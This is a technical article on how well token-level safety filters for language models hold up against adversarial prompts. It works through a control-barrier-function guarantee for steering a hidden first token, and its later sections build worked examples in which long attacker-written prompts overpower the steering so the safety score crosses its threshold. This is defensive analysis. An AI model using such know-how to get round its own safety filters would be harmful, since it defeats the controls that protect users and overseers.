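# How far token-level safety filters withstand adversarial prompts

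## What a token-level safety filter is and what robustness would mean

A token-level safety filter intervenes while a large language model is writing and tries to keep the text within what a scoring function rates as safe. Tokens are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that the model reads and writes. More familiar protections work before or after the text is generated. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes input guardrails, which screen the user's prompt before the model runs, from output guardrails, which screen the finished text before anyone sees it or a program acts on it.

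The design comes from control engineering, where a safety filter monitors the commands going to a machine and overrides one only when it would lead to trouble. Researchers have adapted the proofs along with the design, so some published token-level filters come with theorems. Whether those theorems still help when an adversary writes the prompt is a separate question, which requires some formal definitions to state.

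### How a model produces text

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, describe text generation as a dynamical system, meaning a rule that takes the present state of something to its next state. The state is the whole text so far, x(k), where k counts the tokens that the model has added. A predictor G turns the text into a list P of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. A selector C picks one token t*, the system appends it, and the cycle repeats:

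P(k) = G(x(k)),  t*(k) = C(P(k)),  x(k+1) = x(k) followed by t*(k)

A selector that always takes the most probable token produces the same text each time it is given the same prompt. Miyaoka and Inoue's selector instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so one prompt can yield many texts, and one harmless sample doesn't show that the other possible continuations are harmless.

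The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, typically 10 to 100 of them according to *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025). In each layer, attention adds to every vector a weighted mix of the vectors in the text. Token i's weight on token j is the exponential of a similarity between the two, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the tokens. Token i's weights therefore add up to one, so more weight on one token means less for the rest. A feedforward block, which is a small neural network, then shifts each vector separately, and a normalisation step rescales it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector in the last position to compute the probabilities for the next token. One run through the layers is called a pass, and it produces one token. The rest of the prompt can affect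 that token only through the information that attention carries to the last vector.

Each layer makes a modest change to the vectors it receives, much as each step of a numerical simulation makes a modest change to a planet's position. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, therefore replace the layer number with a continuous time t and treat the tokens as particles that move over a sphere under one another's influence. The particles stay on a sphere because normalisation fixes the length of each vector. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (2026) uses the same picture. This approach lets researchers use a century of mathematics about moving things, but it makes the model less realistic. Geshkovski and colleagues leave the feedforward blocks out of their main analysis and mostly set the trained attention matrices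 to the identity. Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, put the feedforward blocks back because they wanted to build a filter on the model. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), who extend that filter in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, note that the model is still idealised, with no discrete layers, finite precision or sampling. They limit their guarantees to the model and the score, and do not extend them to any deployed system.

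The time variable t runs through the layers of one pass, while k counts tokens. When Silvestre and colleagues prove that something holds for all time, they mean for all t. Their proof follows the last vector through the layers to a single next token. The model then adds that token to the text, and the longer text gives a new starting state, so the guarantee covers one token rather than a whole answer.

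### Three places where a filter can act

| The filter acts on | What the defender changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| the steered first token | the vector of an extra token in front of the prompt, which the user never sees | throughout every pass |
| the opening tokens | the first few tokens of the answer, which the user does see | once, at the start of the answer |
| every token | the probabilities of the candidate next tokens | after each pass |

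Silvestre and colleagues invented the steered first token. They add one token before the prompt, and a controller changes its vector while the model computes. They liken this to prefixing, which puts a fixed text before the prompt to steer the model away from toxic output, except that their prefix is a single token and its vector changes. The defender needs access to the model's internals because the vector has to change between the first layer and the last.

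Setting the opening tokens is much simpler. The defender makes the answer begin with chosen words, such as the start of a refusal, and the model continues from there. Those words are then part of the text like any others.

Filters that act on every token, such as Miyaoka and Inoue's, run after the model's forward pass has produced probabilities for the next token. They score the text that each candidate token would produce and remove the candidates that fail.

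"Controlling the first token" can mean two things. It can mean steering a vector at the very front of the input, which changes during every pass and influences the answer only through the attention that later tokens give it. It can also mean fixing the first word or so of the answer, a discrete choice that the defender makes once. Results about one do not carry over to the other. For example, if an experiment finds that a model whose answer opens with a refusal nearly always completes the refusal, a builder still can't infer how strongly a hidden vector in front of the prompt can move the last vector in layer 30. Likewise, a theorem about the hidden vector does not imply that fixing the answer's first word achieves anything. Below, "steered first token" means the extra token in front of the prompt, and "opening tokens" means the start of the answer.

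### A car, a wall and a barrier

A moving object, such as a car, can illustrate the mathematics behind these filters. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) simulates an object that heads for a wall because its ordinary controller aims at a point on the far side. The safety line is two metres in front of the wall. The clearance, h, is the object's distance from that line, counted as positive before the line and negative past it. The safe set contains all states where h is zero or positive. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as the forward invariance of the safe set.

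For text, the distance comes from a classifier that gives each state a safety score h0. Here h0 is a toxicity score, so a higher score is worse. The defender picks a threshold γ, the highest score that still counts as safe, and the clearance is h = γ − h0.

How does one keep a car behind a line? Mitio Nagumo worked out in the 1940s that it suffices to control what happens on the boundary: wherever h is zero, h must not be falling. That leaves open how to behave on the way there. Some later methods simply forbade the clearance to fall anywhere, which is safe and useless, since such a car may never approach the line at all. The modern condition, which Ames and colleagues survey, lets the clearance fall, but no faster than a decay function of itself:

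dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The car may approach the line quickly when it is far away, but the permitted approach speed shrinks as the clearance h shrinks, and reaches zero on the line. In Moon and colleagues' simplest simulation, the driver sets the speed directly and α(h) is three times h per second, so the car may approach at 18 metres per second when the clearance is six metres, and at 3 metres per second when it is one metre. With α(h) = c·h, the clearance after time t is at least h(0)·e^(−ct). This bound stays positive but shrinks towards zero, so the inequality allows a car (or a text) to get arbitrarily close to the line.

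The clearance changes partly through drift, which is how the state would move without the defender's input. It also changes through that input multiplied by the control authority, which measures how strongly the input can affect the clearance. If every state under consideration has a permitted input that satisfies the inequality, then h is a control barrier function. Such an input always exists where the authority is above zero and the input can be as large as needed. If the authority is zero, the input has no effect, so the inequality holds only if the drift alone satisfies it. Among the inputs that satisfy the inequality, the usual filter picks the one closest to the ordinary controller's choice, so it intervenes only when that choice would violate the inequality.

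On the outer clock, where text grows by whole tokens, Miyaoka and Inoue use a stepwise version:

h(x(k+1)) ≥ r · h(x(k))

The retention factor r, between zero and one, is the share of the current clearance that the next token must preserve. If the clearance is 0.4 and r is 0.5, the next token must leave at least 0.2. The filter removes a token that would leave 0.1, even though the resulting text would still be safe by the threshold. Miyaoka and Inoue want to exclude tokens that steer the text toward unsafe content, as well as those that make it unsafe.

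A driver who controls only acceleration cannot change the speed of approach at once, only the rate at which that speed changes. Steering the first token affects the safety score with the same kind of delay. Moving the token's vector changes the pull of attention on the last vector, which changes that vector's velocity, and only then does the safety score respond. Starting from a safe position is therefore not enough to keep such a system safe.

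Moon and colleagues start their car at several distances from a wall, always driving towards it at 25 metres per second. Their filter's guarantee covers a start only if the speed of approach is at most 4.5 times the clearance. With seven metres of clearance the limit is 31.5 metres per second, so the start is covered. With four metres the limit is 18 and with two metres it is 9, so neither start is covered, although both are on the safe side of the line. The car with two metres of clearance hit the wall. It had unlimited braking power, but the filter's rule did not make it brake hard enough from a start the rule was not built to handle. The car with four metres of clearance did not reach the wall, even though its start was also uncovered.

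Similarly, a prompt can score as harmless at the first layer and still move the model's state quickly towards the threshold.

### Who moves when

When the barrier argument is applied to prompts instead of a car avoiding a wall, the main difference is that an attacker chooses the starting point by writing the prompt.

Robustness is best defined as an order of moves. First the defender fixes the filter: the score, the threshold, the decay function or retention factor, and the rule for choosing the input. Then the attacker, who may know all of this, chooses the prompt. Then the model generates, with the filter running, and the attacker can do nothing more until the next turn of the conversation. The filter is robust if the clearance stays at or above zero at every step for the worst prompt that the attacker could have chosen. (With random sampling one would ask for this with a stated probability.)

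If the attacker chooses a prompt before the defender chooses a filter, robustness becomes a far weaker property. For every prompt there is some filter that handles it, since a defender who already knows that a prompt is malicious can refuse it. Claims of robustness sometimes establish only this weaker property. Someone collects known attacks, tunes a filter until it stops them, and reports success without letting an attacker respond to the finished filter.

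In the barrier framework, a prompt is an initial condition that the attacker chooses. Forward invariance guarantees only that a system that starts inside the safe set stays inside, so an attacker who can start outside the set doesn't need to overpower the filter in the middle layers. The prompt's other tokens also shape the drift through attention. In the construction of Silvestre and colleagues, the prompt affects the score too, because their classifier rates the sentence formed by the prompt and the predicted next token. The map from the last vector to its safety score therefore depends on the prompt, which gives the attacker control over that map as well.

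Some starting states may lead to failure whatever the system does. Pandya and colleagues define the largest safe set as all the states from which at least one course of action avoids failure for good. They measure this by the system's smallest margin from failure when it acts as well as possible; a negative margin means that failure is unavoidable. A car moving too fast near a wall to avoid hitting it is in such a state, and refusing to steer does not help. A text generator can usually avoid failure by stopping. But a filter whose only control input is the vector of the steered first token can only change that vector, not stop the text, so a defender who wants refusal as a last resort has to add it separately.

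Guarantees also differ in which prompts they cover, and the word "guarantee" alone does not reveal which kind is on the table.

A guarantee for typical prompts bounds how often the filter fails on prompts drawn from some distribution, often a test collection. That may be enough for ordinary users, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can search for a prompt that gets through, even if only one in a hundred thousand does.

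Barrier guarantees are guarantees for admissible prompts, meaning they cover every prompt whose starting state meets a stated condition, including prompts an attacker wrote. Singh and colleagues note that both the clearance and its initial rate of change can be computed from the prompt before generation begins, so a defender can check admissibility in advance. They do not address what to do with prompts that fail. A defender could refuse them all so that the guarantee covers every prompt the filter lets through. This would cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, to the extent that ordinary prompts fail the check.

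A guarantee for all prompts has no such condition. This is what people tend to hear when somebody calls a filter provably safe. (The first-token theorem of Silvestre and colleagues does contain the phrase "almost every", but it ranges over the model's attention matrices and has nothing to do with how many prompts are covered.)

### What to check, and in what order

Someone who has to judge such a filter can follow the argument from the theorem out to the running system.

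1. Start with the guarantee. Which clock does it run on, which prompts does it cover, and is it about an idealised model or the one that will run? If there is no theorem, skip to the score and the test, which then have to carry everything.

2. Next comes control authority. The defender's input must be able to change the clearance in every state that the system may visit, and by enough. Singh and colleagues assume an input of unlimited size, and the correction that their filter may need grows without bound as the authority shrinks. An attacker will look for prompts that shrink it.

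3. Then the starting state and the margin. Does the filter compute whether a prompt is admissible, and what happens to one that is not? How much clearance is left over for errors in the model and in the arithmetic?

4. After the first pass there are the later tokens. Every new token makes a new starting state, and a condition that held for the prompt has to hold again for the prompt plus one token, then plus two. For a filter on the opening tokens, this is the stretch where it no longer acts.

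5. The score deserves as much suspicion as the control. A filter can hold the clearance above zero perfectly while the text is harmful, if the classifier misjudges the text. Miyaoka and Inoue, for example, use a classifier whose makers trained it on whole texts, and they warn that it may misread a fragment such as "It is a".

6. Last comes the test. It should use adaptive attacks, which are attacks that people design with knowledge of the defence, and it should report over-refusal next to the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains harmful output, as judged by a stated grader). A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero.

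## The guarantee for a filter that steers only the first token

In a paper for the 2025 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, Silvestre and colleagues argue that a defender who steers only the first token can keep the safety score within its threshold for a whole pass. They say this holds for nearly any smooth score and nearly any choice of attention matrices.

### The model

The steered first token has vector y1, and the last token has vector yk. The vectors between them belong to the rest of the prompt.

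Normalisation decides where these vectors can be. According to Geshkovski and colleagues, most practical models divide each vector by its length and then multiply it by a trained diagonal matrix. The division puts the vector on a sphere, and the multiplication stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Silvestre and colleagues therefore let every token live on an ellipsoid, the set of vectors y with yᵀWy = 1, where W is a fixed symmetric, positive-definite matrix. (If W is the identity, this is the ordinary sphere.)

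In each layer, tokens 2 to k follow the model's usual update rule, with changes scaled by a step size τ. For the first token, the defender replaces this rule by adding τu to that token's vector and normalising the sum. The control input u is a vector that the defender may choose afresh in every layer.

Letting τ shrink to zero turns the layer-by-layer updates into differential equations, with depth as time:

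dy1/dt = Π1 u

dyi/dt = Πi [ Σj aij U yj + F(yi) ],  for i = 2, …, k

The matrix Πi removes the part of a movement that would take token i off the ellipsoid. The attention weight aij is proportional to exp(yiᵀ P yj), and token i's weights add up to one. P determines which tokens attend to which, U determines what a token contributes when others attend to it, and F is the feedforward block. All three may change with t, since each layer has its own trained weights. Real models run several attention heads in parallel and add their outputs, but the formulas here show only one head to keep them short.

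The input u appears only in the equation for y1, so the defender can influence the last token only through the term ak1 U y1, where ak1 is the share of the last token's attention that goes to the first.

The prompt doesn't change during a pass, so the classifier's score h0 depends only on yk, and the clearance is h = γ − h0(yk). The guarantee requires h ≥ 0 at every depth, although the model uses only the final yk to choose a token.

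### Why the clearance responds late

By the chain rule, the clearance changes at the rate

dh/dt = −∇h0(yk) · dyk/dt

where ∇h0 is the gradient of the score, the direction in which it rises fastest. The last token's velocity depends on where the first token is, but not on how fast the first token is moving. So u is absent from this expression, and no choice of u can make the basic barrier inequality, dh/dt ≥ −α(h), true at a moment when it is false. In such a case the inequality depends entirely on the system's natural dynamics, as *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains. Control engineers say that the clearance has relative degree two, because one must differentiate it twice before the input appears.

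The remedy is to treat the inequality itself as something to protect. Define

h1 = dh/dt + α(h)

so that h1 ≥ 0 says exactly that the clearance is falling no faster than α(h) allows. Then require

dh1/dt ≥ −α1(h1)

where α1 is a second function of the same kind as α. This time u does appear on the left. If h1 starts at zero or above, the new inequality keeps it there, by the same reasoning that keeps a car behind a line. And while h1 is at least zero, the clearance obeys the basic inequality, so a clearance that starts at zero or above stays there too.

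For the steered first token, h and h1 must both be at least zero at the start, and a state that meets this condition is admissible. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) proves the general version, for any number of differentiations. The system must start in the intersection of all the sets in the chain, and it then never leaves that intersection.

An example makes this concrete. Singh and colleagues simulate a model with only two tokens, which move on a circle. One can work through a simpler version by hand, with both attention weights fixed at one half, U equal to the identity and no feedforward block. Let θ1 and θ2 be the angles of the two tokens, measured from the direction that the classifier rates as safest. Singh and colleagues' score is h0 = 1 − cos θ2 and their threshold is 0.5, so the last token is safe while it is within 60 degrees of that direction.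 It turns towards the first token at a rate of ½ sin(θ1 − θ2), which gives

h = cos θ2 − 0.5,  dh/dt = −½ sin θ2 sin(θ1 − θ2)

Suppose the last token is at 30 degrees and the first at 90. The clearance is 0.37 and falls at a rate of 0.22. With α(h) = h, h1 is about 0.15, so the state is admissible. If the last token is instead at 50 degrees and the first at 110, the score is still under the threshold, with a clearance of 0.14. But the clearance falls at a rate of 0.33, so h1 is −0.19 and the guarantee doesn't apply.

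### How the first token moves the last

Lemma 3.1 in the paper by Silvestre and colleagues measures the defender's leverage. Let J be the derivative, with respect to y1, of the attention sum that drives the last token. Then

J = ak1 U [ I + (y1 − m) ykᵀP ],  with m = Σj akj yj

Here I is the identity matrix and m is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the last token's attention.

The formula comes from moving the first token by a small vector v. Its direct contribution to the sum, ak1 U y1, changes by ak1 U v, which accounts for the I in the bracket. The move also changes the first token's similarity to the last by ykᵀPv, which redistributes attention. The weight on the first token changes by ak1(1 − ak1) times that amount, while every other weight akj changes by akj ak1 times that amount in the opposite direction. Summing the token vectors, each multiplied by the change in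 its weight, gives ak1(y1 − m) times ykᵀPv, which accounts for the rest of the bracket.

Both effects are proportional to ak1, the last token's attention weight on the first token, so a weight of 1% multiplies the whole expression by 0.01. With several heads, we add up their J matrices, each multiplied by that head's attention weight.

(An implementer should watch one detail. The normalising sum that Silvestre and colleagues print contains an extra factor, the square root of the number of entries in a vector, so that their weights add up to less than one. Their lemma is correct for weights that add up to one, as they do here.)

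The last token can move only along the ellipsoid, so the useful part of J is ψ1 = Πk J, which maps a movement of the first token along the ellipsoid to the resulting change in the last token's velocity. The feedforward block contributes nothing to ψ1, because F(yk) doesn't depend on y1. That is why Silvestre and colleagues could add feedforward blocks to the earlier attention-only model without losing control of it.

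The input's contribution to dh1/dt is then

q · u = −∇h0(yk) · ψ1 Π1 u

Reading from right to left, u sets the first token moving, ψ1 converts that movement into a change in the last token's velocity, and the gradient converts this change into an effect on the score. If L is the rate at which h1 would change with no input, the filter has to satisfy

L + q · u ≥ −α1(h1)

In the two-token example, q is −½ sin θ2 cos(θ1 − θ2). In the same admissible state as before, with the last token at 30 degrees and the first at 90, h1 would fall at a rate of 0.32 without input, but the rule with α1(h1) = h1 allows a rate of only 0.15. Since q is −0.125 there, the defender must turn the first token back towards the safe direction at 1.4 radians per unit of depth to make up the difference. If the first token is at 115 degrees instead, q is only about −0.022, and the required speed rises to about 15 radians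 per unit of depth.

### The theorem

Theorem 3.1 concerns an open region of states that contains every admissible state. It says that h is a second-order control barrier function, so that a suitable input exists at every depth and in every state of the region, under these conditions:

- The score h0 is twice continuously differentiable.
- The gradient of the score is nonzero at every state in the region, except possibly in the interior of the admissible set.
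- The map ψ1 is surjective throughout the region and at every depth: whatever change in the last token's velocity one asks for, some movement of the first token produces it.

If the pass also starts in an admissible state and the defender always applies an input that satisfies the inequality, the toxicity score never exceeds γ during that pass.

The proof splits the states by whether the gradient is zero. Where it is nonzero, surjectivity means that q is also nonzero, so a large enough u can make h1 rise as fast as the inequality requires, whatever the drift.

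Where the gradient is zero, no input affects h1, so the drift alone has to satisfy the inequality. But dh/dt is also zero there, so h1 = α(h), which is positive as long as there is some clearance. Silvestre and colleagues then choose a linear α1 steep enough to allow the worst fall in h1 that the drift can cause at these points. On the circle, the score is flat at θ2 = 0, where h and h1 are both 0.5. The drift there lowers h1 at a rate of at most 0.25, and α1(h1) = h1 allows a rate of 0.5, so the filter can leave the first token unchanged.

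This also makes the gradient condition less restrictive than it looks. A flat point with positive clearance has a positive h1, so it is in the interior of the admissible set, where the theorem permits flat points. A flat point above the threshold is outside the admissible set, and one can usually draw the region to exclude it. The remaining requirement is that the score not be flat exactly at the threshold. If it is, a defender can usually move γ a little. A classifier that outputs a probability may be nearly flat close to zero and one, so a threshold near either end would be a poor choice.

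Surjectivity, by contrast, is a stronger condition than the proof requires. The filter only has to push the last token in the direction that lowers the score, so a nonzero q would be enough. Silvestre and colleagues require surjectivity, which covers every direction, because it doesn't depend on the classifier. Once the attention matrices have this property, a defender can change the score without checking the model again.

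### Why "almost every" choice of attention matrices

Proposition 3.1 gives a reason to expect a model to have a surjective ψ1. Silvestre and colleagues fix a depth and a state, then ask which matrices P and U would make J singular, meaning that its determinant is zero. That determinant is a real-analytic function of the entries of P and U, since it combines sums, products and exponentials and never divides by zero. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a polynomial in one variable is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots. A single example with a nonzero determinant therefore shows that J is invertible for all P and U outside a set with no volume.

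Their example sets P to zero and U to the identity. The last token then attends equally to all k tokens, and with one head J is the identity divided by k. Its determinant is positive, which is enough for the argument, but it can be very small. With 100 tokens and vectors of 1,000 entries, it is 10 to the power −2000.

Silvestre and colleagues combine this with the theorem to get their main result, Corollary 3.1. They conclude that if the score satisfies the gradient condition, h is a second-order control barrier function for almost every choice of attention matrices. If the matrices were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of drawing ones for which this fails would be zero. Trained matrices are not random draws, however, and Singh and colleagues warn against reading the result as an empirical claim about pretrained models.

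The step from J to ψ1 also has a gap. An invertible J is not enough, because ψ1 acts only on movements along the ellipsoid and then discards the part of the result that points along yk. On the circle, J is half the identity everywhere, so its determinant is one quarter and it is invertible. But when the two tokens are at right angles, the first token's sideways pull on the last is at its maximum. Turning the first token slightly changes only the part of the pull along yk, which normalisation removes, so ψ1 is zero.

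One can repair the proposition by applying the same argument to the determinant of ψ1, with a different U as the example. But the gap matters in practice because Singh and colleagues propose to certify a deployed model by checking that the determinant of J is nonzero. Anyone building this filter should check ψ1 instead, or compute q directly.

The proposition also applies to only one state at a time, and Singh and colleagues note that the exceptional matrices may differ from state to state. The theorem requires ψ1 to be surjective in every state of its region at once, which no choice of matrices can achieve on the circle.

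### What speaks for the design

*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) classes the design as test-time alignment, which regulates a model while it runs and so avoids the expense of further training. The defender doesn't retrain the model or edit the user's prompt.

Unlike a fixed safety prefix, the steered token can respond to the prompt at each layer. Silvestre and colleagues suggest using the original model's own dynamics as the default choice, from which the filter departs as little as possible.

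There is also some independent reason to choose the first position. In models that write from left to right, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token influences all the others without being influenced by them. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues survey results on such models, without feedforward blocks, as depth grows without limit. If U is the identity in every head, the first token stays fixed and, from almost every starting state, all the other tokens converge to it.

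Rodríguez Abella and colleagues also tested two older language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B, by repeatedly feeding the final layer's vectors back into the first layer. Across 100 random prompts of 200 tokens each, the vectors gradually lined up with the first one, even with the feedforward blocks in place. When GPT-2 XL was given an ordinary English sentence, its output still contained many different words after one run through the layers, but after four runs it was only the word "The", repeated. The filter has only one run to act, so these results are better evidence for steering the first token than for how strongly doing so controls the output.

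The computation is attractive too. Because u enters the inequality linearly, the permitted inputs form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The filter doesn't have to search for the permitted input nearest to the ordinary one, u0, because Singh and colleagues give a formula for it. With the barrier condition above, it reads

u = u0 + max(0, −α1(h1) − L − q · u0) q / |q|²

If u0 already satisfies the inequality, the second term is zero and the filter leaves u0 unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds the smallest change along q that satisfies it. (Silvestre and colleagues print α instead of α1 in their definition of the permitted inputs, apparently by mistake; Singh and colleagues restate it with α1.) Each step requires the classifier's gradient and some derivatives of the model's dynamics. Singh and colleagues estimate that this takes a small constant multiple of the compute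 needed to evaluate the dynamics once, but they haven't measured it on a pretrained model.

The guarantee's most useful feature for a builder may be that it requires little of the score. The score can be any quantity read from the last token, not just toxicity, provided it is smooth and not flat at the threshold. Many classifiers fail the smoothness condition because they use the rectified linear unit, a popular component whose graph has a corner. Silvestre and colleagues propose replacing such a classifier with a smooth approximation. If the two scores never differ by more than η, keeping the smooth score at or below γ − η keeps the original at or below γ. A classifier that returns scores but no gradients, such as one accessed through another company's API, would also need a substitute of this kind.

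### What the theorem covers

The paper by Silvestre and colleagues contains no experiment. Its theorem establishes that suitable inputs exist, but the paper does not cover how to design the controller or how well any particular program would find and apply those inputs inside a language model. Singh and colleagues later ran a version of the filter on their two-token model, and the clearance never fell below zero in 150 trials from admissible starts. They claim only that this checks the mechanism in a model whose state consists of two angles.

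The theorem covers only one pass. It does not guarantee that the next pass, which runs on the text plus the predicted token, will start in an admissible state.

Depth is continuous in the theorem, so the defender can adjust u at every instant, but in a real model the defender can adjust it only once per layer. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain that a residual network, in which each layer adds a change to its input, can follow the differential equation as closely as one likes if the weights are suitably regular, there are enough layers, and the steps are small enough. An existing model, however, has a fixed number of layers, and the theorem does not bound the resulting error.

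The ellipsoid is also an idealisation. Another common form of normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a trained scale and shift. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues show that theoretical results for the sphere also hold for this normalisation if the trained scale is the same for every entry. They conjecture that, for arbitrary scales, the tokens still lie on a surface that one could smoothly deform into a sphere.

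Finally, the theorem allows an input u of unlimited size. In the continuous model, this lets the defender change h1 at any rate wherever q is nonzero, even if ak1 is tiny. An actual layer normalises after the input is applied, so a very large u only points the first token in the direction of u. The defender can put that token anywhere on the ellipsoid, but its effect on the last token is still ak1 U y1, and ak1 depends on how much attention the rest of the prompt attracts.

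## Whether the first token can outweigh the rest of the prompt

The defender influences the last token only through the term ak1 U y1, and the attacker writes most of the tokens that compete with the first token for attention. Silvestre and colleagues handle this competition by assuming that ψ1, the map from movements of the first token to changes in the last token's velocity, is surjective in every state of a region that contains all the admissible states.

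The next question is whether any model can meet that requirement. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues, a group that includes all three people who proved the theorem, restated the result in 2026 without a correction. Singh and colleagues come closest to commenting on the problem. They treat surjectivity as something to certify for each deployed model, but they don't ask whether any model could pass that certification over the whole region. The calculations from here to the discussion of clustering do not come from the literature, so every step is shown.

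### Longer prompts need larger inputs

Suppose that without any input the barrier inequality fails by an amount s. The smallest input that makes up the difference has size s/|q|.

Take the matrices from the proof of Proposition 3.1, P = 0 and U equal to the identity, which make every attention weight 1/k. Then ψ1 is the projection Πk divided by k. Since q is proportional to ψ1, it also shrinks as 1/k. A prompt 100 times longer therefore needs an input 100 times larger to make up the same shortfall. (The extra factor in Silvestre and colleagues' normalising sum doesn't change this ratio.)

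The continuous model allows an input of that size, but speed only helps if there is somewhere useful for the token to go.

### The pull has a maximum

When the depth and every token except the first are fixed, the last token's position is fixed, and so are the clearance h and the gradient of the score. The quantity h1 = dh/dt + α(h) still depends on the first token, y1, because it contributes to the last token's velocity.

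The function h1 is smooth in y1, and y1 lies on an ellipsoid, which is a closed and bounded surface without an edge. So h1 reaches a maximum somewhere on the ellipsoid. At that maximum, moving y1 slightly in any direction along the surface leaves h1 unchanged to first order. Since q · u measures exactly this first-order change, the input has no effect on h1 there, however large the input is.

Now suppose that the gradient of the score is nonzero at the last token. q · u is minus the gradient times the change in velocity that ψ1 produces. This is zero for every u only if all the velocity changes available to the defender are perpendicular to the gradient. In that case ψ1 cannot produce a change in the direction that would lower the score, so it is not surjective. This holds for any P and U, any number of attention heads and any feedforward block.

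If the original state is admissible, the state at the maximum is too. Moving y1 to the maximising position leaves h unchanged and cannot lower h1, so both remain at zero or above. If the gradient is zero, h1 doesn't depend on y1. Every position of the first token is then admissible, and the same argument works with any other direction in place of the gradient.

If there are any admissible states, ψ1 is not surjective in at least one of them. Theorem 3.1 follows from its conditions, but no transformer can satisfy them.

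This does not contradict Proposition 3.1, which applies to one state at a time. A defender uses the same matrices for many states, and every set of matrices has some bad states among them.

When P = 0 and U is the identity, the last token can be pictured as the north pole of a globe. Normalisation removes the part of each token's contribution that points along the axis, which leaves the token's projection onto the plane of the equator, divided by k. The first token's contribution therefore stays within a disc of radius 1/k, and it reaches the rim when the token is on the equator.

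On a circle, this gives ψ1 = cos(θ1 − θk)/k. This is zero when θ1 and θk differ by a right angle, so the determinant check fails at that angle for a prompt of any length, as it did with two tokens.

The version of the theorem by Singh and colleagues has a less demanding condition, since it requires only that the state remain in a region where the defender has authority. The argument above therefore does not make it vacuous. But to resist a strong drift, a filter moves the first token towards the position where the token's pull is strongest, which is on the edge of the region. The certificate is therefore most likely to stop applying when the prompt causes the strongest drift.

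### A prompt that the first token cannot hold

A loss of authority can be harmful because the drift that accompanies it is not always gentle, as the following example shows.

This example uses the circle, score and threshold from the two-token example, so the last token is safe within 60 degrees of the safest direction. There are now 12 tokens: the steered first token, ten prompt tokens, and the last token. Again P = 0, U is the identity, there is no feedforward block, and every token attends to every token, including itself. Each attention weight is c = 1/12, and a token at angle θj turns a token at angle θi at the rate c sin(θj − θi).

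The ten prompt tokens start at 150 degrees and the last token at zero. The score is zero and the clearance is 0.5, its largest possible value. The clearance isn't changing, because the score is flat at that point. So h1 = α(0.5), which is positive for every decay function, and the state is admissible wherever the first token starts.

The ten prompt tokens obey identical equations, so they keep a common angle φ. The motion is

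dθk/dt = c [10 sin(φ − θk) + sin(θ1 − θk)]

dφ/dt = c [sin(θ1 − φ) + sin(θk − φ)]

The defender affects the last token only through the term sin(θ1 − θk), which is never below −1, so steering can slow the last token by at most c. As long as the gap φ − θk is between 30 and 150 degrees, its sine is at least one half, so the ten prompt tokens contribute at least 5c and the last token rises at a rate of 4c or more. At 4c, or one third of a radian per unit of depth, it covers 60 degrees by t = 3.14.

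The gap stays in that range. The prompt tokens fall at a rate of at most 2c, or no more than 30 degrees in 3.14 units, so φ is still at least 120 degrees when the last token reaches 60. At the other end, where the gap is 150 degrees, the prompt tokens rise by at most 0.5c while the last token rises by at least 4c, so the gap shrinks.

The last token therefore crosses the threshold whatever the defender does. If the defender pulls it back as hard as possible throughout, by keeping the first token 90 degrees behind it, the crossing comes at about t = 1.8. (With the normalising sum that Silvestre and colleagues print, c is 0.0589 and everything takes √2 times longer, so that the bound of 3.14 becomes 4.4.)

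Steering also fails for all matrices close enough to these, because the bounds leave some slack and a small enough change to P and U changes the velocities too little to prevent the crossing. The choices for which steering fails therefore fill a positive volume, so the words "almost every" do not exclude them. The score also meets the gradient condition, since it is flat only at zero degrees, deep inside the admissible set, and at 180 degrees, which one can leave out of the region. The claim in Corollary 3.1 that a barrier function exists for almost every choice is therefore wrong as stated.

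Most models that generate text use left-to-right (causal) attention, and Silvestre and colleagues apply their result to it too. Causal attention helps the defender because token i divides its attention among only i tokens. The second token gives the first a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/12, so the defender can shift the early part of the prompt much faster.

A longer prompt makes up for this. Put 100 prompt tokens at 130 degrees and start the last token at zero again. Consider whichever prompt token has strayed furthest to one side. The other prompt tokens can only pull it back, and the first token, whose weight is at most 1/2, can pull it outward at no more than half a radian per unit of depth. All 100 tokens therefore stay within t/2 radians of where they began, which gives

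dθk/dt ≥ (100 s − 1)/102

where s is the smaller of sin(130° − t/2 − θk) and sin(130° + t/2 − θk), with t/2 converted to degrees. Integrating this bound numerically takes the last token past 60 degrees before t = 1.5, again for every possible steering.

An attacker against a real model has much less freedom than in this example. The attacker can only choose tokens from a vocabulary, and the trained weights determine their vectors. Real vectors also have thousands of entries, while those in the example have two. The example refutes the general guarantee but doesn't show how often a pretrained model would receive such a prompt.

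### The assumption that would repair it

The missing condition concerns the threshold itself. Wherever a permitted prompt can bring the last token to a score of exactly γ, some position of the first token must be able to stop the score from rising:

max over y1 of { −∇h0(yk) · Πk [ Σj akj U yj + F(yk) ] } ≥ 0

In words, the first token must be able to move the score away from the threshold at least as strongly as any permitted prompt can move it toward the threshold. If the maximum is negative in some state the prompt can reach, the score crosses the threshold there and no steering can prevent it. A builder would want the maximum to be strictly positive, to leave a margin for error.

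In the model with equal attention on a circle, the condition holds for all prompts only if there is at most one token between the first and the last. The first token and every prompt token each pull with a strength of at most 1/k, so two prompt tokens on the unsafe side, at a right angle to the last token, together outweigh the first.

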